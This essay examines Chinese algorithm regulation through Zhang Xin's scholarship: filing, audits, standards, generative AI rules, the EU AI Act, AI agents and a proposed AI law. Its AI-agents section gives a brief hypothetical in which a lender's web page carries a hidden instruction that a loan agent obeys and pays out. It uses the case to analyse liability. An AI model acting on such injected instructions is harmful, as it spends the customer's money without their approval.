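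How filing is classified has practical effects. Under Chinese law a ministry cannot create a licence through its own rules, so the first position would put the whole scheme in doubt. If filing counted as official confirmation, a company could try to use its filing number as a defence when its algorithm caused harm. Liu Tianlong chooses the fourth position, arguing that officials check the form of the file and not its substance, and that a licence would hold back new technology. But in the same article Liu recommends strict review and firm approval before a service starts, which would amount to a licence. The current text instead allows a provider to launch first and file up to ten working days later.

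The 2025 article *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* ("The current state and future direction of algorithm filing for generative AI") says that the authorities do not fully perform their filing duties and that supporting rules are missing. It recommends clear procedures for receiving filings, random inspections, and lighter treatment for companies with good compliance records. Lighter treatment would give companies a reason to cooperate, but a good filing record is weak evidence that an algorithm is fair.

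The registry does more to inform the regulator than to provide public accountability. Sheehan and Du write that before it existed, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". It also gives officials a base for later demands, and the government has already built on it. Sheehan's 2024 study describes how the deep synthesis rules amended the registry soon after the recommendation rules created it.

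### Audit: checking a system in use

Zhang published an article on algorithm audits with a co-author in 2022. An audit examines an algorithm's design, data or results against a stated standard. Unlike an assessment made before launch, an audit can examine what a system has done, and someone other than the operator can carry it out. An auditor with the lender's files would see that it had approved 50 applicants from group A and 30 from group B. The auditor could also submit test applications that differ only in home address.

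Fu Ranran (2023) describes the stages of an audit in *大数据时代算法审计构想* ("A conception of algorithm audit in the big data era"). Professionals draw up a plan, assess the risks and examine the facts against a set standard. They then reach a conclusion, and write and publish a report. After that, the responsible people answer for any failings and the auditors follow up, whereas filing more or less stops once the file is complete.

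Audit also avoids part of the dispute over secrecy. The 2023 article *生成式人工智能视阈下算法审计的制度构建与路径创新* ("Building algorithm audit for generative AI") explains that auditors can reconcile openness with trade secrets by combining document review with technical tests. A company can show an auditor material that it would never publish. Even Shen, the critic of transparency duties, could accept such an audit.

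Chinese law contains parts of an audit system. The recommendation provisions tell providers to review their own models, data and results regularly. The PIPL requires compliance audits, and since May 2025 any company that handles the personal information of more than ten million people has had to complete one at least every two years. These audits cover compliance with data protection law, which addresses only some of the harm an algorithm can do. In April 2026 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council went further for gig workers. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 27)* (2026) reports that their guidelines call for regular audits of platform algorithms and for platforms to consult unions and worker representatives on pay and estimated task times.

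The profession needed to do this work hardly exists yet. Liu Guocheng and Yang Lili (2024), both at Nanjing Audit University, write in *人工智能时代算法审计的研究态势、运行机制和实践策略* ("Research trends, mechanisms and strategies for algorithm audit") that China has no standard procedure or workable mechanism for auditing algorithms. They suggest examining the people responsible, the data, the program and the consequences, in turn. *数字平台算法审计* ("Algorithm audit of digital platforms", 2025) adds that audit still needs a clear legal status, professional rules and channels for publishing results. It proposes that state auditors take charge, internal auditors do daily supervision and private firms attest to the results.

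### Technical standards: what to measure

An auditor needs a definition of fairness and a way to measure it before reporting that a lender is fair. Technical standards can supply both, along with a common format for assessments and filings. Zhang wrote about standards for AI in 2021.

Wan and Peng (2024) apply the idea to disclosure in *Research on Implementing Algorithm Transparency through Standardization*. They argue that the law accepts transparency in principle but courts have no clear standard for it, so companies can answer demands for disclosure by citing privacy, trade secrets or technical difficulty. A standard could specify what a filing must contain and when an operator owes an explanation. This would remove much of the discretion that makes the registry's public entries so uninformative.

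Standards, however, raise their own accountability problem. *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (Zhu 2024) calls Chinese standard-setting "state-guided but enterprise-led". Companies know the technology best, but they benefit from tests that their products already pass. Some questions are also political, such as how large a gap between groups a lender may leave unexplained, and technical committees are poorly suited to settling them.

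A standard also does not bind anyone by itself. *论人工智能标准与法律协同治理体系之构建* ("Building a system of joint governance by AI standards and law") argues that even mandatory standards are not a formal source of law, so legislation has to give them force. Jia illustrates the resulting gap with a February 2024 technical document on the security of generative AI services, the first national text to set out in substance what an algorithm security assessment should cover. Assessors mark each item "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", but Jia notes that nobody has yet decided how to use the results.

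Zheng Ying, Zhang Xinliang and Zhang Xuefei (2025) found in *Research on the Standardization Development Status, Challenges, and Countermeasures* that standardization work on generative AI was still at an early stage, with a clear shortage of standards for both the technology and its applications.

### Did Zhang's proposals shape the rules?

Zhang could have had some influence on these duties, given the dates. Her 2021 article on impact assessment came out before the CAC released its draft recommendation provisions, which Toner and colleagues date to 27 August 2021. But the first draft of the PIPL, from October 2020, already required a risk assessment before automated decision-making, so that duty did not originate with her 2021 article. She had raised impact assessment in 2019, although the GDPR was by then an obvious model for a data protection law.

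The content of the rules is better evidence about Zhang's influence than the dates are, and it mostly counts against a strong influence. If officials read her proposal, they left out much of what was distinctive in it. She wanted both external and internal assessment, with attention to the people an algorithm affects. The registry relies on a self-assessment that only the regulator sees, and it covers algorithms based on their power over public opinion.

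Citations show that other scholars take Zhang Xin's work seriously. Huang lists her 2019 article as one of only three representative Chinese works on algorithmic trust. She is less prominent in the literature on filing. Liu Tianlong's thirty references include studies of the registry by Xu Ke and Zhang Jiyu, but nothing by Zhang Xin. Academic citations also do not show what officials read.

Advisory work would be more direct evidence of Zhang's influence on the rules. Sheehan's 2023 study singles out CAICT and a Tsinghua University institute among the bodies that feed ideas into the rules, but does not mention UIBE among them. Zhang may have advised officials privately, but the public record shows only that she argued early for duties that China later adopted in a different form.

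## Regulating generative AI and AI agents

Zhang's 2023 article in *Modern Law Science* is about how the law can hold anyone to account for a system with many uses, such as a large language model. An auditor can test a credit-scoring model because it does one job for one lender, but a large language model may read loan files for a bank and write advertisements for a shoe shop.

### How large models strain accountability

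Zhang argues that the size, extensibility and range of uses of large models make transparency, fairness and accountability all harder to achieve. The abstract of her 2023 article gives no examples, but a bank that rents another company's general-purpose model to read loan files and recommend decisions would have trouble with all three.

Transparency is the first problem, because the bank reaches the model over a network and cannot inspect it. The bank can still change an applicant's income and rerun the file to see whether the recommendation changes, but the model may give a different recommendation even when the file is unchanged.

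Fairness becomes harder to test because the model's developer doesn't know that a bank will use it for credit decisions, and can't check every use a customer might invent. Errors also spread further. If 20 banks rent the same model, an applicant it misjudges can no longer escape the mistake by applying elsewhere.

Accountability is hard to assign because several companies shape the result. One trained the model, another may have adapted it for finance, and the bank wrote the instructions, so each can plausibly blame the others. Zhang published two more articles in 2023, one on the data risks of generative AI and one on governance along its production chain, where this problem arises.

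### Do her three models of regulation hold up?

In Zhang's classification, the EU regulates AI by risk, China by regulated party and the United States by application. She places all three approaches in an AI "1.0 era" of narrow systems.

The bank's model shows roughly why none of these approaches suits a general-purpose system. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act assigned systems to risk tiers by intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose until a customer chooses one. American credit regulators can reach the bank but can't easily reach the company that trained the model. Chinese rules put most duties on the service provider, and it is unclear which of the companies counts as the provider.

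The European and American labels are fairly uncontroversial, but the Chinese one is harder to defend because China names its rules after technologies, and most descriptions of the rules start with the technology. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, with separate rules for particular technologies, uses and risks. Zhang Linghan, in *China Daily* in April 2026, calls it "small, fast and targeted". Deng Jianpeng and Ma Wenjie (2024), in *人工智能"逐案设法"治理模式的优化* ("Improving the 'case-by-case' model of AI governance"), describe rule-making one problem at a time.

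Zhang Xin's label can still be accurate if it describes who carries a duty rather than what triggers one. The deep synthesis provisions, for example, apply to a technology but give separate duties to service providers, their technical suppliers and users. *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径* ("Structural features of China's AI governance policy and ways to improve it"), a quantitative study of policy texts from 2017 to 2024 by Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2025), offers some support. It recommends keeping up the pressure on managers, developers and suppliers while bringing the users of AI into the core of governance, which suggests that the texts concentrate on certain parties. But the EU AI Act also divides its duties among providers, deployers, importers and distributors, so the label does little to distinguish China's approach.

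Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025) of Peking University sort the same jurisdictions differently in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* ("Paternal prevention, guardian supervision and companion regulation"). They compare legal tools, enforcement bodies, courts and local experiments:

- The EU practises "paternal prevention", with strict general rules that try to stop harm in advance.
- The United States practises "guardian supervision", in which existing agencies mostly step in afterwards.
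- China and the United Kingdom practise "companion regulation", in which the state supports companies and watches them closely at the same time.

Zhang's scheme would probably group Britain with the United States, since both leave AI to the regulators of particular industries. Ling and Ma separate the two countries because Britain has a data protection regulator that fills gaps and coordinates the other regulators, and because it has national statutes for particular fields, such as its 2024 law on self-driving vehicles. They describe the CAC as having a leading role in China similar to that of Britain's data protection regulator.

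The term "companion regulation" sounds milder than the Chinese arrangement it describes. Ling and Ma report that Chinese regulators can demand source code and require a security review before a generative AI service launches, and they compare such controls to the EU's. They say they do not intend to rank the models, though their abstract presents companion regulation as possibly the more effective path. Their scheme helps explain how closely the Chinese state works with companies, but Zhang's is more useful for accountability because it at least directs attention to each party's obligations.

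Her description of China has since changed. In her 2025 commentary, she describes a framework that grades AI applications by the risk of each setting, which sounds much more like her 2023 label for the EU. The shift may reflect new Chinese policy as much as a change in her views.

### What governance-type regulation would change

The three parts of governance-type regulation, Zhang's alternative, are broad headings without specific instructions. The table's second column gives one interpretation of what they would mean for the bank's rented model, and the other columns cover the two main bodies of rules for comparison.

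| Part of the proposal | What regulators might do | Interim Measures | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and coordinated powers | The CAC and the financial regulator pool what they know about the model, and outside researchers can contribute | Seven bodies issued the text together, but each supervises its own field | The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models; national authorities oversee most uses |
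| Mixed methods | A binding ban on discrimination, a standard for testing it, and rewards for reporting faults | Binding duties on data and content, plus support for shared computing power and public training data | Binding duties, technical standards and a voluntary code of practice |
| Compatible measures | Several agencies accept the same test report | Filing and security assessment carry over from older rules | One statute with common definitions, beside separate data protection law |

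The bank and the developer would gain most from the third part, because they would no longer have to prove the same thing repeatedly. The applicant would gain most from the first, if pooling information let a regulator trace a bad refusal back to the model.

The first part also carries a risk, because when several agencies share a power, each can assume that another is using it. That recreates among regulators the problem that Zhang finds among companies, so somebody would have to lead. The proposal is also so general that nearly any regulator could claim to follow it already. Deng and Ma are more specific. They too favour soft law, meaning guidance, standards and company commitments that do not bind like statutes, but they also want lawmakers to give up the goal of zero risk and to evaluate rules after adopting them, so that they can change bad ones.

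### The Interim Measures and the labelling rules

Under the Interim Measures, a provider is responsible for illegal output as the producer of online content. It must obtain its training data lawfully, take steps against discrimination, protect users' personal information and handle complaints. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

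The April draft had required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. Under the July text, providers are to take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable. The text also calls for "inclusive and prudent" supervision, graded by category, which is close to Zhang's vocabulary. But Chinese officials had used "inclusive and prudent" for years, so the resemblance is only weak evidence of Zhang's influence.

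The measures leave out organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A bank's public chatbot would fall under them, but its internal tool for reading loan files would not. An applicant refused a loan would have to rely on Article 24 of the PIPL, whose wording is unclear. The final text did not close this gap, which supports Zhang's complaint about rules organised around the service provider.

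A paper by other scholars, *论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径* ("Legal risks and governance of generative AI"), also finds flaws in some of the measures' clauses and methods, though it finds that they provide a basic framework. It recommends widening the lawful use of copyrighted and personal data in training. For content, it suggests borrowing from "constitutional AI", a technique in which developers train a model against a written set of principles, and using continuous feedback to assess output.

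China's rules on synthetic media come closer to governing a whole production chain. Under the deep synthesis provisions of 2022, a provider must verify users' identities and label content that could mislead the public. If a tool edits someone's face or voice, the provider must tell the user to get that person's consent. The 2025 labelling rules add a division of labour:

1. The service that generates the content adds a visible or audible notice where people might be misled, and puts a hidden mark in the file's data.
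2. The platform that distributes the file checks for the hidden mark and warns viewers. If there is no mark but the uploader declares the content, or the platform detects signs of AI, it gives a more tentative warning.
3. Users who post AI-generated content have to declare it.

The hidden mark identifies the provider, so an injured person knows whom to approach first. But the mark is easily lost, because a screenshot of an image does not carry the original file's data. Labels also do not help the loan applicant, whose problem is a decision rather than a misleading picture.

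### The EU's answer to general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act was still a draft when Zhang criticised risk-based regulation. The version the EU adopted in 2024 kept the risk tiers. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, sets heavy requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes. It does not restrict most other uses.

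The EU then added a second set of duties based on the model rather than its use. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

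These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission can fine developers for breaking them from August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

Zhang was right that the original tiers did not suit general-purpose models, since the EU had to add a second set of rules for them. But the addition also suggests that she was too quick to call for a full replacement. Because the EU extended its risk-based law, the bank in the example could now demand documentation from the model's developer. The computing threshold is a crude test, though, because it does not measure how people use a model, and better training methods can produce a capable model with less computation.

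### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans a task and carries it out in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Unlike a chatbot, which can give a user bad advice about a loan, an agent can sign for the loan itself. Zhang's 2024 paper *论人工智能体的模块化治理* ("On the modular governance of AI agents") discusses these newer systems.

Engineers commonly divide an agent into a language model, a memory, a planner and a set of tools. The table illustrates how a regulator could use that division to assign responsibility for an agent that finds and applies for loans on a customer's behalf. This allocation is not Zhang's own.

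| Module | What could go wrong | Who could best prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | It misreads the interest rate | The company that trained it |
| Memory | It keeps an old salary figure, or leaks a new one | The company that runs the agent |
| Planner | It applies to ten lenders at once and damages the customer's credit record | The company that designed the agent |
| Tools | A payment interface accepts a transfer that the customer never approved | The company that offers the tool |

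Dividing an agent this way lets a regulator test each part and makes each company responsible for something it controls. It works less well when the harm comes from how the parts interact. Suppose a lender's website contains a hidden instruction to accept the lender's offer. The model reads the instruction, the memory stores it, the planner handles it as the customer's request, and the payment tool carries it out. Every module may have met its own specification, but the customer still needs one party who is responsible for the whole agent. That would presumably be the company that sold it, which could then recover money from the other companies.

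China's first national policy framework for AI agents, released in May 2026, divides oversight differently. MLex's *China unveils first national framework for AI agents with tiered oversight* (2026) reports that its tiers are based on setting and risk, and that the internet regulator, the main economic planning body and industry authorities released it together. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, agents in high-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls. Low-risk fields will rely on self-regulation. The framework also requires that users keep the final decision and be able to see what an agent does.

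The same document sets a target of 70% adoption of agents across major industries by 2027. This target is hard to reconcile with the rule about users, because people who supervise many agents tend to approve whatever appears on the screen. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees the 2026 measures on ethics, agents and human-like AI as a shift from broad principles to more detailed, risk-based rules. If Zhao is right, China is moving towards an approach that Zhang Xin had called outdated.

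Chinese lawyers are already working on who is to blame when AI agents make mistakes. Xie Silin and Zhao Peng report in *当AI开始替你决策，犯错了谁担责？* ("When AI starts deciding for you, who answers for its mistakes?") that the Guangzhou Internet Court heard a case involving an AI agent in April 2026. They also interview Zhong Chun of Jinan University, who wants regulators to move from controlling content to controlling behaviour. Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, proposes rules on agents' identity, authorisation, records and control, as Chen Bin reported for *China Science Daily* in September 2026. Records may matter most, because without a log of what the loan agent read, planned and did, neither a court nor anyone applying a modular scheme could establish which part failed.

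### "Safe, reliable, controllable"

Zhang's April 2025 newspaper commentary on Xi Jinping's speech discusses some of the same topics. Zhang treats "safe" as the minimum, meaning that AI must not threaten people, organisations, society or the state, whether through its own flaws or through attack and misuse. "Reliable" means that a system keeps working as intended under the conditions it was built for. "Controllable" covers the development of AI as well as the power to shut a system down. To support these goals, she describes monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with the response varying by risk so that developers keep some room for trial and error.

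Zhang lists loss of control over the technology as a danger, after bias, privacy leaks, deepfakes and lost jobs, but does not discuss it separately. The hard questions about shutting down an advanced system are who decides, on what evidence, and whether a shutdown is still possible. A company can switch off its own service, but once it has released a model for download, nobody can recall every copy.

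She also wants "soft" and "hard" law to work together. Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui (2024) explain the case for this in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路* ("Improving soft-law governance of AI"). Hard law adapts too slowly to AI, while soft law is flexible but has little authority and nobody to enforce it. They recommend improving the procedures for making soft law and backing it with binding rules. Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang find that hard law already dominates in China, so what is missing seems to be mainly soft law.

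The commentary criticises unnamed Western countries for technology blockades and ends by offering China's experience to other countries as a "toolbox". This matches Chinese diplomacy. China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, according to HSF Kramer, a law firm that tracks AI rules. A year earlier, the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance had called for safe, reliable, controllable and fair AI. Zhang's 2024 article called fairness the most urgent issue in AI governance, but it is not among the three goals she explains in 2025. She mentions it only in passing, as something China balances against efficiency.

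### The proposed AI law

A general AI statute could define who is responsible for what along the production chain, but progress toward one has been slow. Hu Ming and Hong Tao (2024) note in *我国人工智能立法的模式选择与制度展开* ("Choosing a model for China's AI legislation") that the State Council included an AI law in its 2023 legislative plan. In June 2025, according to HSF Kramer, representatives from the National People's Congress proposed a law that would classify risks and set duties throughout an AI system's life.

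Official interest picked up again in 2026. China.com.cn reported in July that China intended to speed up legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, which could mean one statute or several. In November, Chen Lu of the *Beijing News* reported that Yang Xiangbin of the Ministry of Justice had said AI legislation should move forward. Li Shuguang wants a basic law soon. No such law had passed by early December 2026.

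Scholars have made their own proposals for an AI law without waiting for the government. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, an expert draft by Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and others, sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse, and would allow developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases. Hu and Hong prefer a basic law with two branches, one to promote the industry and one for technical standards. *中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China"), the June 2026 essay, argues against building a statute around a list of risks. It traces many of those risks to a mismatch between a system's power to act and its intelligence, and proposes that the law match both to the task.

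Zhang Xin's current positions could allow her to take part in drafting this legislation. CyberBRICS's *Beijing 2026 Global AI Governance Conference Agenda* (2026) lists her as vice dean of UIBE's law school and deputy secretary-general of the China Law Society's body for cyber and information law. At the conference, she moderated a session after remarks by an official from the Supreme People's Court. Her role there brought her together with people who shape legislation, but it does not show that she helped draft this legislation.
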